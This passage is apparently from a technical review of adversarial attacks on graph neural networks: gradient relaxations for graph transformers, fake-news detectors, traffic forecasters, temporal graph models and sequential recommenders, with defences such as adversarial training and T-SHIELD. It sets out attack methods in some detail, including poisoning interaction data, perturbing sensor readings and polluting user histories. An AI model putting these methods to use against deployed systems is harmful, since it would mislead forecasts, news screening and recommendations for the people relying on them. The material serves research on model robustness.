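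1. On any graph with only whole edges, the relaxed network gives the same output as the original.
2. Between such graphs, the output changes without jumps and has a gradient almost everywhere.
3. The relaxed network doesn't need excessively more time or memory.

The attacker uses the relaxed network only for the search, and tests the resulting whole edges on the original network.

### Interpolating between path lengths

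For Graphormer, Foth and colleagues give an edge of value a the length 1/a, so a whole edge still has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long. The distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path between them. They compute the bias for that distance by interpolating linearly between the learned biases for the two nearest whole-number distances.

Suppose the learned numbers are 1.0 for distance 1, 0.4 for distance 2 and 0 for distance 3. Two nodes are three steps apart, and the attacker considers joining them directly:

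| Value of the new edge | Its length | Shortest distance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

At an edge value of 0.4, the distance is halfway between 2 and 3, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20. A small increase in the edge value shortens the path and raises the bias at a rate of 2.5, which gives the attacker a usable gradient.

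A value of 0.2 doesn't change the distance between this pair, because the old three-step path is still shorter. This is partly intended, since an edge with a low value will probably be absent from the final graph. But the distances also give no gradient for this new edge until its value passes one third. Small values do change the number of connections. A node with three whole edges and one edge of 0.4 has 3.4 connections, so its vector is the sum of 60% of the vector for three connections and 40% of the vector for four.

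### Relaxing sparse attention and eigenvectors

For SAN's attention between joined nodes, Foth and colleagues add the logarithm of the edge's value p to the attention score w. Softmax turns the sum into

attention weight of node j = p_j e^(w_j) / Σ p_k e^(w_k)

so the edge's value simply multiplies the node's share before normalisation. If a node has two whole edges and one edge of value 0.25, all with a score of 0, the weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. At p = 1, each is 0.33, and at p = 0 the third node drops out. The attention between unjoined nodes uses log(1 − p) in the same way. To keep the gradient finite, p never falls below 10⁻⁹ in the experiments. The same relaxation works for the local layers of Polynormer.

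For the eigenvectors, they use perturbation theory, which estimates how eigenvectors move when a matrix changes a little. If an attack changes the Laplacian by δL, then to a first approximation

change in λ_j = u_jᵀ δL u_j

change in u_j = Σ u_i (u_iᵀ δL u_j) / (λ_j − λ_i), summed over all i with λ_i ≠ λ_j

Both are simple functions of δL, so the attacker can compute gradients without differentiating the eigenvector routine. When eigenvalues are equal, the method first picks the eigenvectors that fit the planned change. In the 2 × 2 example, it would start from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would remove the jump.

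The approximation is least reliable when two eigenvalues are close, because the corresponding term is divided by the gap between them. A gap of 0.001, for example, multiplies the term by 1,000. Foth and colleagues therefore also tried pushing the eigenvalues apart by at least 0.0001, using the smallest change that preserves the eigenvectors, and then backpropagating through the eigenvector routine. This worked about as well as the approximation.

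GRIT needs no special treatment because its random-walk probabilities already change smoothly with an edge's weight. For example, if a node has two edges of weight 1 and one of weight 0.5, a walker at that node takes the 0.5 edge with probability 0.5/2.5, or 20%.

### Attacks on clusters, discussion threads and fake news

The experiments are white-box evasion attacks on four datasets. CLUSTER contains artificial graphs of about 117 nodes in six groups, with one labelled node per group, and the network has to assign every node to its group. Reddit Threads contains small graphs without node features that show which users reply to each other, and the network has to recognise discussions. Two fake-news datasets, politifact (politics) and gossipcop (celebrities), contain trees of users who retweeted a news story.

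Foth and colleagues attacked the first 50 test graphs in each dataset with four random seeds. Each search took 125 gradient steps, drew 20 sets of whole edges and kept the most damaging one. For comparison, they ran a random search with the same number of model evaluations, and they also transferred attacks from a graph convolutional network.

On the fake-news trees, the attacker leaves the original retweets alone and attaches real users from other trees, with their features unchanged. The search gives each added user a probability of belonging to the tree:

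p_i = 1 − Π (1 − a_ij p_j), with the product over the neighbours j of user i

A user with edges weighted 0.4 and 0.5 to two original members of the tree gets a value of about 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The attack adds the logarithm of this value to the attention scores, as in SAN. If the final result isn't a tree, the attack removes edges until it is.

The next table shows percentage accuracy before and after the adaptive attack with all relaxations switched on. The figure in brackets is the accuracy after random search.

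| Dataset and budget | Graphormer | GRIT | SAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER, 1% of edges | 77.9 → 52.6 (66.5) | 79.0 → 44.1 (69.1) | 76.1 → 54.0 (65.7) |
| CLUSTER, 1%, edges of labelled nodes protected | 77.9 → 60.0 (70.3) | 79.0 → 65.3 (72.3) | 76.1 → 63.3 (68.9) |
| Politifact, 10% | 92.0 → 67.0 (85.0) | 98.0 → 34.5 (76.0) | 86.0 → 83.5 (86.0) |
| Gossipcop, 10% | 98.0 → 38.0 (61.5) | 84.0 → 75.0 (82.0) | 98.0 → 91.5 (87.5) |

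On CLUSTER, a budget of 1% is about 20 edges. Most of the changes involved the labelled nodes, the only ones that identify the groups. If an attacker cuts a labelled node off from its group and connects it to another, the original answer may no longer be the best, so the first row partly measures the fragility of the task. Attacks on CLUSTER also transferred well between models, which fits that explanation. The second row is better evidence about the networks, and accuracy there still fell by 13 to 18 points.

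On CLUSTER, all five graph transformers kept higher accuracy than the message-passing networks at small attack budgets, although they were also more accurate before the attack. The models differed less on Reddit Threads. Accuracy there fell close to zero for most of them once the attacker could change up to 80% of the edges, but these graphs have no node features, so such a budget lets the attacker change nearly all of the network's input.

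The largest differences appeared in fake news detection. Gossipcop trees average 58 nodes, so a 10% budget allows about six added users, which was enough to cut Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to 38%. The graph convolutional network was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. Global attention may contribute to these transformers' vulnerability, since it lets an added user influence every other node in the first layer, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

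The robustness ranking of the three transformers changes between tests. On CLUSTER, GRIT did worst when the attack was unrestricted and best when the labelled nodes' edges were protected. SAN came second in the protected test but lost the least accuracy on both fake-news datasets, politifact and gossipcop. GRIT's results on these two datasets are uncertain because its columns look swapped in the published table. Before the attack, Graphormer and SAN were both more accurate on gossipcop than on politifact, but the table reports GRIT as far less accurate on gossipcop. If the columns are swapped, GRIT and Graphormer are about equally fragile on gossipcop, but GRIT loses much less accuracy on politifact (9 points against Graphormer's 25).

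Foth and colleagues also checked whether the added users stand out. One proposed defence removes nodes whose features are less similar to their neighbours' than any in the training data. This defence would remove none of the added users, because no attacked graph had a similarity below the training range.

### What SAN's apparent robustness means

SAN was the exception on Reddit Threads, where changes computed on a graph convolution did more damage than the adaptive attack. On gossipcop, random search left 87.5% accuracy and the adaptive attack left 91.5%, a difference of two graphs out of 50. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one who guesses, so SAN's score is partly due to a poor search.

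Switching off the gradient through the eigenvectors strengthened the attack on politifact, lowering SAN's accuracy to 77.5%, compared with 83.5% with the gradient on. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation adds noise to the gradient or makes the search harder. This noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because backpropagating through the eigenvector routine left accuracy at 82.0% on politifact and 94.0% on gossipcop.

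SAN's robustness may also come partly from its settings. A parameter γ divides its attention between connected and unconnected nodes, giving unconnected nodes a total share of γ/(1 + γ). With the tuned values of γ, this share was 9% on CLUSTER, 1.4% on politifact, 0.4% on gossipcop and 0.005% on Reddit Threads. On the last three datasets, the tested SAN therefore attended almost only to neighbours, although its encodings still described the whole graph.

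Adding relaxations didn't always strengthen the attack on the other models either. With Graphormer on CLUSTER, using only the gradient through the numbers of connections cut accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 52.6% when the attack also used path lengths. When the labelled nodes' edges were protected, the same restriction made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 68.5% instead of 60.0%. On fake news, the gradient through the added users' probabilities was enough by itself, cutting Graphormer's accuracy to 38.5% on gossipcop. Foth and colleagues recommend trying the relaxations separately and keeping the strongest result. Their main experiments used all of them together, so some accuracies in the table are too high.

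Attacks computed on other graph transformers offer a first test that takes little compute. On the gossipcop dataset, they transferred better than attacks computed on the graph convolutional network, and the best of them sometimes beat the adaptive attack.

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) contrasts this with certificates, which prove a lower limit. *EvA* (2025) describes randomised smoothing, which can provide such a proof for any model. The defender classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The vote shares change only slowly as the input changes, so a large majority guarantees the same answer for all inputs within some distance. The method needs no gradients, so Graphormer's whole-number distances would not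 prevent its use. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network.

### Adversarial training

Foth and colleagues then used their attack to train a graph convolutional network and Graphormer, which was one of the least robust models in their tests. To save time, they adapted "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch of training graphs several times and updates both the attack and the network's weights at every repeat. On politifact, they trained with a budget of 15% and four or six repeats. On gossipcop, they used budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, with four or five repeats.

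Adversarial training did little to make the graph convolution more robust on either dataset. Graphormer became much more robust and outperformed the adversarially trained graph convolution by a large margin, even though it had been the weaker model after ordinary training. Foth and colleagues show these results as curves and give no accuracy figures.

They attribute the difference to flexibility. In a graph convolution, the numbers of connections fix how much each neighbour contributes, so the network can't learn to give a suspicious neighbour less weight. A transformer can learn to do this through its queries and keys. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) had already found that more flexible message passing, which learns how to spread information along the edges, can adjust to altered edges. The graph attention network in the benchmark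 of Zheng and colleagues also gained a lot from adversarial training, though only against transferred attacks.

Flexibility is a plausible explanation, but the experiment compares only one transformer with one rigid network. Adding a message-passing network with learnable weights would show whether global attention has any advantage of its own. Politifact is also very small, with 314 graphs, only 20% of which are used for training.

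The search handles each graph in a batch separately, so training needs at least twice the batch size times as many model evaluations as usual, or at least 64 times as many for a batch of 32 graphs. It also has to recompute the positional encodings for every altered graph, whereas developers normally compute them once before training.

### Newer graph models

*Uncovering Strong Lottery Tickets in Graph Transformers* (Ito et al., 2025) reports that sparse subnetworks of graph transformers use 2 to 32 times less memory at comparable accuracy and are more robust to adversarial changes. Given SAN's results, such gains are worth checking with several kinds of attack.

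Spectral encodings were a weak point in OpenGraph, one of the newer graph foundation models, which apply a single model to graphs from many domains. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tests the layer that maps these graphs to a common set of vectors. When the attacker could alter the vectors directly, most of the models were no more fragile in this layer than a plain graph network. The exception was OpenGraph, which computes its vectors from the graph's spectrum and collapsed at a fifth of the budget. Altering edges is a more realistic attack, because attackers can rarely edit a model's internal vectors, and it reproduced only part of this damage.

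An attacker with access only to the inputs broke three of the six models. Whether a model failed depended on how directly its last part used the common vectors, and accuracy on clean inputs didn't predict which models would fail. Attempts to make the layer more robust failed against an adaptive attacker, but attacked inputs could be detected in the models whose common vectors had few dimensions.

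## Attacks on traffic forecasts and networks that change over time

Many graphs change over time, unlike the citation networks, discussion threads and retweet trees of the last two sections, which stay fixed while a model classifies them. Road sensors report new speeds every five minutes, and people send messages or edit web pages at particular times. Models for such data combine a graph network with a sequence network, so an attacker's change can spread to neighbouring nodes and to later time steps.

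### How a change spreads through space and time

A traffic forecasting model treats road sensors as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Its graph layers combine each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours, and its time layers combine readings from different moments. The time layers can be convolutions (as in STGCN), a recurrent network (DCRNN) or attention (ASTGCN). Graph WaveNet, a common target of attacks, learns the links between sensors from the data.

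Suppose that sensors A, B and C lie in a row along a road. At each step, every sensor's state becomes 0.6 times its own old state plus 0.2 times the old state of each neighbour. If an attacker raises A's state by 1, the change spreads as follows:

| Step | Change at A | Change at B | Change at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

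The change fades at A while it is still growing at C. The sensitivity is a product, as in a recurrent network, but a table with an entry for every pair of sensors replaces the single factor w. Many forecasting models also predict one step at a time and use each forecast as input for the next, so an error in the first forecast carries over into all later ones.

### Attacking a forecast without knowing the future

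The attacks on classifiers raise a loss that depends on the right answer. For a forecast made at 11:30 about traffic at 11:35, the right answer doesn't exist yet, so an attacker acting in real time needs a substitute for it.

In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) pull the forecast towards an "opposite state". If a sensor's current speed is below the dataset's average, the target is the highest speed in the data, and otherwise it is the lowest. They found that this did more damage than assuming traffic will stay as it is and pushing the forecast away from the current speed. The attacker only needs to guess whether traffic will be fast or slow, which is easier than guessing the exact speed.

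This white-box attack changes the readings of a single sensor. To find the most damaging one, it computes one fixed perturbation for the whole network, then applies it to one sensor at a time and counts how many forecasts are wrong by more than 5 km/h. A genetic algorithm reduces the number of sensors to try. In the test, it found the same sensor as an exhaustive search in 1,104 seconds instead of 1,795. The attack then computes a new perturbation for that sensor as each set of readings arrives.

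The next table shows the relative increase in the average percentage error of 15-minute forecasts on PeMS, a set of speed readings from 200 sensors in California.

| Attack | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise at the chosen sensor, up to 15 km/h | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Sensor with the most connections, up to 15 km/h | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Chosen sensor, up to 15 km/h | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
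| All 200 sensors, up to 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |

These losses are modest, since an error of 5% would rise only to about 5.8%, but they come from changing only 0.5% of the sensors. The damage was also uneven, with the error rising by more than 30% at 17 to 22 sensors. In one example, a sensor connected to the attacked one by highway was badly affected, while another was affected much less.

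The best-connected sensor was a poor target for the attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that a graph layer dilutes the sensor's false readings by averaging them with those of its many neighbours. They did not test any defences.

### Choosing the most influential sensors

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) attacked 10% of the sensors and reselected them as traffic changed. In place of the true future traffic, they used the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the forecast would be compared with itself, so the loss would be zero and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

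The attack works in two stages:

1. Run a few steps of PGD on all sensors, average the gradients over a batch of inputs, and pick the sensors whose readings have the largest effect on the loss.
2. Start again from the unaltered readings and run PGD on the selected sensors only.

The main target was Graph WaveNet, which forecast the next hour of traffic from the previous hour. The table shows its mean absolute error on two traffic-speed datasets, PeMS-BAY (325 sensors around San Francisco Bay) and METR-LA (207 sensors in Los Angeles County).

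| Attack on 10% of sensors | PeMS-BAY | METR-LA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 6.35 |
| Ordinary PGD, random sensors | 4.99 | 7.89 |
| Ordinary PGD, best-connected sensors | 4.91 | 7.90 |
| Two-stage attack | 6.13 | 7.72 |
| Two-stage attack with momentum | 5.67 | 7.94 |

The error tripled on PeMS-BAY, which Liu and colleagues report as a 67.8% degradation because they divide the increase by the error under attack instead of the original error. On METR-LA, the error rose by only a quarter, and choosing the sensors carefully barely helped the attack.

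The large rise on PeMS-BAY isn't directly comparable to the 15% from the single-sensor attack. The attacker on PeMS-BAY changed more sensors and could shift each reading by up to half the full speed range. A change that large would probably be easy to notice, whereas variations of 15 km/h are common in the data.

In an ablation, selecting influential sensors contributed little even on PeMS-BAY. The error was still 5.90 with random sensors and the second stage unchanged, but only 4.60 when ordinary PGD noise on the selected sensors replaced the second stage. Selection may matter more for other models. The error of MTGNN, which also learns its own graph, rose from 2.15 to 14.96 under the two-stage attack and to only 5.47 under ordinary PGD on random sensors, but no ablation separated the effects of the two stages for this model.

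Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the attack can change the network's internal signals:

size of change ≤ (λβC)^L × ε × √η

Here η is the number of attacked sensors, ε the budget per sensor, C the largest number of connections any sensor has and L the number of layers. The constants λ and β cap how much the weights and the activation function can enlarge a signal. With two layers, doubling C quadruples the limit. The proof treats every layer as a graph layer, so it doesn't describe how errors spread through time.

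Adversarial training was effective against the simpler attacks. In a white-box test on PeMS-BAY, attacking random sensors raised the error of an ordinary Graph WaveNet from 2.03 to 6.15. A Graph WaveNet trained on examples from the two-stage attack had an error of 2.47 when random sensors were attacked and 2.09 on clean data. Liu and colleagues tested this defence only against attacks that chose sensors at random or by their position in the network, so how well it resists the two-stage attack is unknown.

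### Networks with a memory for each node

Temporal graph networks process a list of interactions, each consisting of two nodes and a time, such as "user 12 edited page 40 at 09:15". Their usual task is to predict future interactions. TGN, the standard target, keeps a memory vector for every node. When nodes u and v interact, it updates u's memory by

message = (memory of u, memory of v, time since u's last interaction)

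new memory of u = GRU(old memory of u, message)

and updates v's memory in the same way. The GRU is the gated recurrent unit described earlier. To predict a link, TGN combines each node's memory with those of its past neighbours through attention, and a classifier turns the two results into a probability.

A false interaction between two nodes therefore alters both of their memories. Whenever either node interacts with a third, part of the change passes into the third node's memory. The GRU's gates determine how much of the change remains after each update.

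Three other models often serve as targets. JODIE updates its nodes with recurrent networks. TGAT has no memory and applies attention to each node's past neighbours. DySAT divides the history into snapshots and applies attention within and between them.

Studies of these models measure accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks the true partner against other candidates, typically 100 chosen at random, and its score is the average of 1/rank, multiplied by 100. If the true partner comes first half the time and fourth the other half, the score is 62.5. Random ranking would score about 5.

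### What an attacker may do to a list of timed interactions

In an ordinary graph, an attacker chooses which edges to change, but in one that changes over time they also have to choose when each false interaction takes place. The timing matters because information can only flow forwards in time. If a false link joins A and B at 10:00, it can affect C through an interaction between B and C at 11:00, but not through one at 09:00. An early change can reach more nodes, but it also leaves more time for later interactions to overwrite it.

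Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, proposed four limits that later work has adopted or adapted:

1. The number of false interactions may not exceed a fixed share of the real ones.
2. Their times must follow the same distribution as the real times, so that they don't appear in the middle of a quiet period.
3. Both nodes must have been active shortly before.
4. No node may receive too many false interactions within a short time.

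These rules make a false interaction look ordinary, but the attack is still large. The usual budget is 30% of the interactions. For a dataset of 157,474 Wikipedia edits, with 70% used for training, that means about 33,000 false edits in the training data alone.

### T-SPEAR and a filter against it

T-SPEAR, by Lee and colleagues, is a poisoning attack that only adds interactions. The attacker doesn't know the target model but can see the entire dataset, including the later interactions used as test data. The attacker trains a TGN as a stand-in for the target and uses it to score possible links between recently active nodes. T-SPEAR then adds links with very low scores, which fit the graph's history worst.

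T-SPEAR first pairs off the nodes so that each appears once and the total score is as low as possible, because simply taking the lowest-scoring pairs would use the same few nodes repeatedly. It then keeps the lowest-scoring pairs from this pairing, and repeats the process if there are too few.

The defence, T-SHIELD, uses the same kind of score. During training, it drops interactions that the model scores as unlikely, using a threshold that rises as the model improves. It also penalises sudden changes in a node's vector from one interaction to the next. The table shows TGN's MRR with 30% false interactions. MOOC records which course materials students open, and UCI records messages between students.

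| Dataset | No attack | Random interactions | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR, with T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 |

Random false interactions caused most of the loss on Wikipedia and nearly half of it on MOOC. T-SPEAR's careful choice of interactions added six or seven points to the loss. Nearly all of T-SHIELD's benefit came from its filter. Under T-SPEAR, the filter alone raised TGN's score by 11.0% on average, and the filter and penalty together raised it by 11.2%.

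T-SHIELD was well suited to countering T-SPEAR, because T-SPEAR adds the kind of low-scoring interactions that the filter is designed to detect. An adaptive attacker could choose interactions that score just above the threshold, but Lee and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Deleting likely links and adding unlikely ones

The High Impact Attack of Jeon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, also deletes interactions. The attacker sees all the training data but not the target model, and again trains a TGN as a stand-in. The attack gives each node an impact score:

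impact = 0.5 × growth in connections + 0.3 × betweenness + 0.2 × connections within its community

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Around high-impact nodes, the attack deletes interactions that the stand-in predicts with especially high probability. It also adds links that the stand-in predicts with very low probability.

With a 30% budget, TGN's MRR fell from 80.5 to 46.3 on Wikipedia and from 61.8 to 38.0 on MOOC. Across five datasets and the four models, scores fell by 35.6% on average, compared with 23.7% under T-SPEAR.

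Jeon and colleagues' comparison with T-SPEAR is unreliable. Many of their baseline scores are identical to those of Lee and colleagues, who added false interactions to the training, validation and test data, whereas Jeon and colleagues altered only the training data. Jeon and colleagues' baseline scores for JODIE on Reddit are also identical to Lee and colleagues' scores for JODIE on MOOC, a different dataset.

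The ablations on Wikipedia are more informative. They all use TGN, and a lower MRR means a stronger attack.

| Version of the attack | MRR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 46.3 |
| Only fast-growing nodes | 46.8 |
| Only nodes that bridge communities | 47.9 |
| No community detection | 50.1 |
| Only deletions | 50.9 |
| Only additions | 52.5 |
| Random nodes | 55.9 |
| Best-connected nodes | 63.4 |

The attack worked better when it combined additions with deletions and when it avoided the best-connected nodes. Choosing nodes by growth alone, which depends on time, or by bridging alone, which depends on the structure of the graph, worked almost as well as combining the two. The impact score was not always the best way to choose nodes. On LastFM, a music dataset, choosing the best-connected nodes lowered TGN's MRR to 16.2, compared with 18.6 for the full attack.

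Jeon and colleagues call the attack stealthy because it changed the graph's structure less than T-SPEAR did and produced fewer inconsistencies in time (0.4% versus 1.3%). They did not test it against an anomaly detector or a defence.

### An attack without a stand-in model

*LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) presents LoReTTA, an attack that needs no stand-in model and no data beyond the training set. It replaces each important interaction it removes with a false one. The false interactions follow limits like those of T-SPEAR, join only nodes that have never interacted, and keep each node's number of connections about the same. On the Wikipedia dataset, LoReTTA took 370 seconds, compared with 4,299 for T-SPEAR, which has to train its stand-in.

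Pal and colleagues tried 16 ways to choose what to remove. Some score individual edges by their place in the graph, such as how well connected their nodes are. Others find moments when the importance of nodes shifts sharply and remove the interactions at those moments. The table compares one method of each kind, with a budget of 30% and TGN as the target. For this comparison, T-SPEAR also altered only the training data. Enron is a set of company emails.

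| Dataset | No attack | T-SPEAR | Random removal | Removal by connections | Removal by moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 32.1 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 30.9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| Enron | 27.9 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 20.3 |

The last three columns all include the false replacements. Even random removal followed by replacement beat T-SPEAR on three of the four datasets, so much of LoReTTA's strength comes from combining deletions with additions. LoReTTA may also make more changes than T-SPEAR. Its budget supposedly covers both deletions and additions, but the procedure uses the whole budget on deletions and then adds an edge for each one removed.

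Removal by moment worked about as well when the attacker could see only 20% of the training set as when they could see 80%. TGN scored 57.2 on the Wikipedia dataset with 20% access and 58.3 with 80%.

T-SPEAR should do less damage when it alters only the training data, but on MOOC the model scored 32.1 under this attack, far below the 48.2 that Lee and colleagues measured when T-SPEAR altered all the data. A model trained on altered data may perform better when the test data contain similar alterations. On Enron, deleting interactions without replacing them raised TGN's score from 27.9 to between 41 and 54, which suggests that scores on this dataset are a poor measure of damage.

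### How LoReTTA fared against defences and detectors

Pal and colleagues tested four defences on TGN. The results below are for removal by connections.

| Defence | Wikipedia | UCI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 17.5 |
| Keeping only the main patterns in the graph (SVD) | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Dropping links between dissimilar nodes | 27.6 | 8.1 |
| T-SHIELD, filter only | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| T-SHIELD | 10.3 | 6.0 |

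On UCI, SVD recovered more than half of the lost performance, but every other defence reduced performance further. Pal and colleagues attribute these further losses to the filters' mistakes, since only about 30 to 40% of the interactions they removed were false. With a budget of 30%, removing interactions at random would do about as well.

A score of 6 is close to random ranking, and poor filtering alone may not explain it. T-SHIELD may have discarded so much data that the model could hardly learn. Pal and colleagues don't report how their version of T-SHIELD performs on clean data, a result that would show whether the attack or the setup caused the low score.

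They also ran four anomaly detectors and call LoReTTA practically undetectable, because no detector exceeded 0.7 in both precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of false interactions it finds). This claim is too strong, because the detector F-FADE found 28% of the false interactions from removal by connections on Wikipedia, with a precision of 1.00, and 44% on UCI, with a precision of 0.98. A defender could remove these while losing almost no real interactions. However, they set each detector's alarm threshold with a method that requires knowing which interactions are false, so detectors might do worse in practice.

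### Whether the graph or the memory is the weak point

Lee and colleagues argue that T-SPEAR is strong against TGN and JODIE because false interactions distort the memory these models keep of each node. If memory were the main weakness, these two models should consistently lose more of their MRR than TGAT and DySAT. The table shows the percentage of its original MRR that each model lost on Wikipedia, using Pal and colleagues' results for T-SPEAR and for LoReTTA with removal by moment.

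| Model | Memory | T-SPEAR | High Impact Attack | LoReTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | yes | 13 | 42 | 33 |
| JODIE | yes | 19 | 65 | 55 |
| DySAT | no | 11 | 42 | 27 |
| TGAT | no | 23 | 60 | 17 |

Only the LoReTTA column fits the explanation. TGAT lost the most under T-SPEAR and lost more than TGN under the High Impact Attack. The models also differ in many ways besides memory, so even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence.

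LoReTTA's two ways of choosing which interactions to remove come closest to separating the effects of the graph from those of timing. Choosing interactions by when they happened did more damage on Wikipedia, and choosing them by their connections did more on MOOC and Enron. But this compares ways of finding vulnerable data and doesn't identify which part of the model fails. The choice by timing also depends on the graph, because its measure of importance follows paths from node to node. None of the three studies switches off a model's memory or its neighbour attention while keeping the rest unchanged, and neither traffic study does the equivalent for graph and time layers.

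## Attacks on recommendations and combinatorial solvers

Recommenders rank films or products much as the temporal graph models in the last section rank the nodes that a user may interact with next. A route planner outputs a tour, which may be slightly or much longer than necessary. Attacks on either kind of system can succeed to different degrees, so researchers measure how far an item moves in the ranking or how much worse the solution becomes.

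### Replacing one or two items in a user's history

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the earlier ones, in order. In profile pollution, an attacker alters this history, for example through malware on the user's computer. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, developed a white-box attack that replaces one or two items. It resembles word substitution, but a catalogue has no synonyms, so the attack uses the recommender's own embeddings to judge which items are alike:

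1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of every item in the history. To promote a target item, the attack lowers the loss for predicting that item. To spoil the recommendations, it raises the loss for the item the recommender currently ranks first.
2. Pick the one or two items with the longest gradients.
3. Move each picked embedding one step along the signs of its gradient, in the direction that serves the attack. Replace the item with the catalogue item whose embedding points most nearly the same way, provided that its cosine similarity to the original item is at least 0.5.

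Yue and colleagues attacked four recommenders. NARM is a recurrent network with an attention module, and SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker are transformers. The measure is NDCG@10, which scores an item 1/log₂(rank + 1) if it is in the top ten and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The table shows scores before and after the attack. The averages cover five datasets, including ML-1M, a set of film ratings.

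| Recommender | User's real next item, average | User's real next item, ML-1M | Promoted item, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM (recurrent) | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.62 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
| SASRec | 0.58 → 0.39 | 0.55 → 0.14 | 0.09 → 0.19 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.58 → 0.39 | 0.54 → 0.16 | 0.08 → 0.16 |
| Locker | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.60 → 0.16 | 0.08 → 0.15 |

When the attacker only wanted to make the recommendations worse, the recurrent model's performance dropped about as much as that of SASRec and BERT4Rec. Of the four models, it was the easiest to manipulate into recommending a chosen item.

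Popular items were much easier to promote than obscure ones. The attack raised target items' scores by an average of 0.18 in the most popular third of the catalogue but only 0.04 in the least popular third, so a seller with an unknown product would gain little from it.

Yue and colleagues suggest that dense datasets, in which users have interacted with a large share of the items, make recommenders more robust. They cite score drops of 9.5% on LastFM, the densest dataset, and 37.5% on the sparse Beauty dataset. But scores fell by more than 70% on ML-1M, the second densest. The attacker could replace two items on ML-1M and only one elsewhere, so the number of replacements allowed may matter more than density.

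The scores before the attack are also suspiciously high. On a dataset with 18,345 films, NARM's top ten included the correct film for 94% of users. The recommenders probably ranked it against only a small sample of other films, as is common in this literature, so the attack could have a different effect when they rank the full catalogue.

The dispute over whether edge edits preserve the true label also applies to recommenders, in a milder form. Editing a user's history doesn't change the user's recorded next choice, but the edited history may justify a different recommendation.

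### Training on blends of similar items

Yue and colleagues propose Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling to make recommenders less sensitive to such replacements. Two items are neighbours if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. During training, the method replaces half of the items in each history with random blends of their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. The blending weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. Each direct neighbour gets, on average, twice the weight of each second-degree neighbour.

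They compare this with a form of adversarial training that searches for the worst blend. The search starts with all the weight on the original item, then takes three gradient steps that can shift weight to any item in the catalogue. The next table shows how much NDCG@10 for the real next item fell under attack, averaged over the five datasets.

| Recommender | No defence | Dirichlet sampling | Adversarial training |
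|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| SASRec | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Locker | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Yue and colleagues report that Dirichlet sampling reduced the fall in scores under attack by 28.5% on average and adversarial training by 34.4%, although their introduction claims over 50%. Part of NARM's smaller fall after adversarial training came from a lower starting score. Its score without an attack dropped from 0.60 to 0.58, while its score under attack rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. SASRec's score on clean histories did not fall, and its score under attack rose more, from 0.39 to 0.48.

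### Estimating the effect of an added item on training

The substitution attack computes the gradient only once and then must use a real item near the target point. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, avoid both steps by scoring real items directly. They also call their attack profile pollution, but unlike the evasion attack of Yue and colleagues, it is a poisoning attack, because it adds items to the histories on which the recommender then trains.

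The attacker wants to know how each possible addition would change the trained model, but can't retrain it millions of times. An influence function estimates the change from the model's current weights:

influence = −(gradient of attack loss) · H⁻¹ (gradient of loss on altered history − gradient of loss on original history)

The attack loss is low when the model recommends the target item. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Du and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

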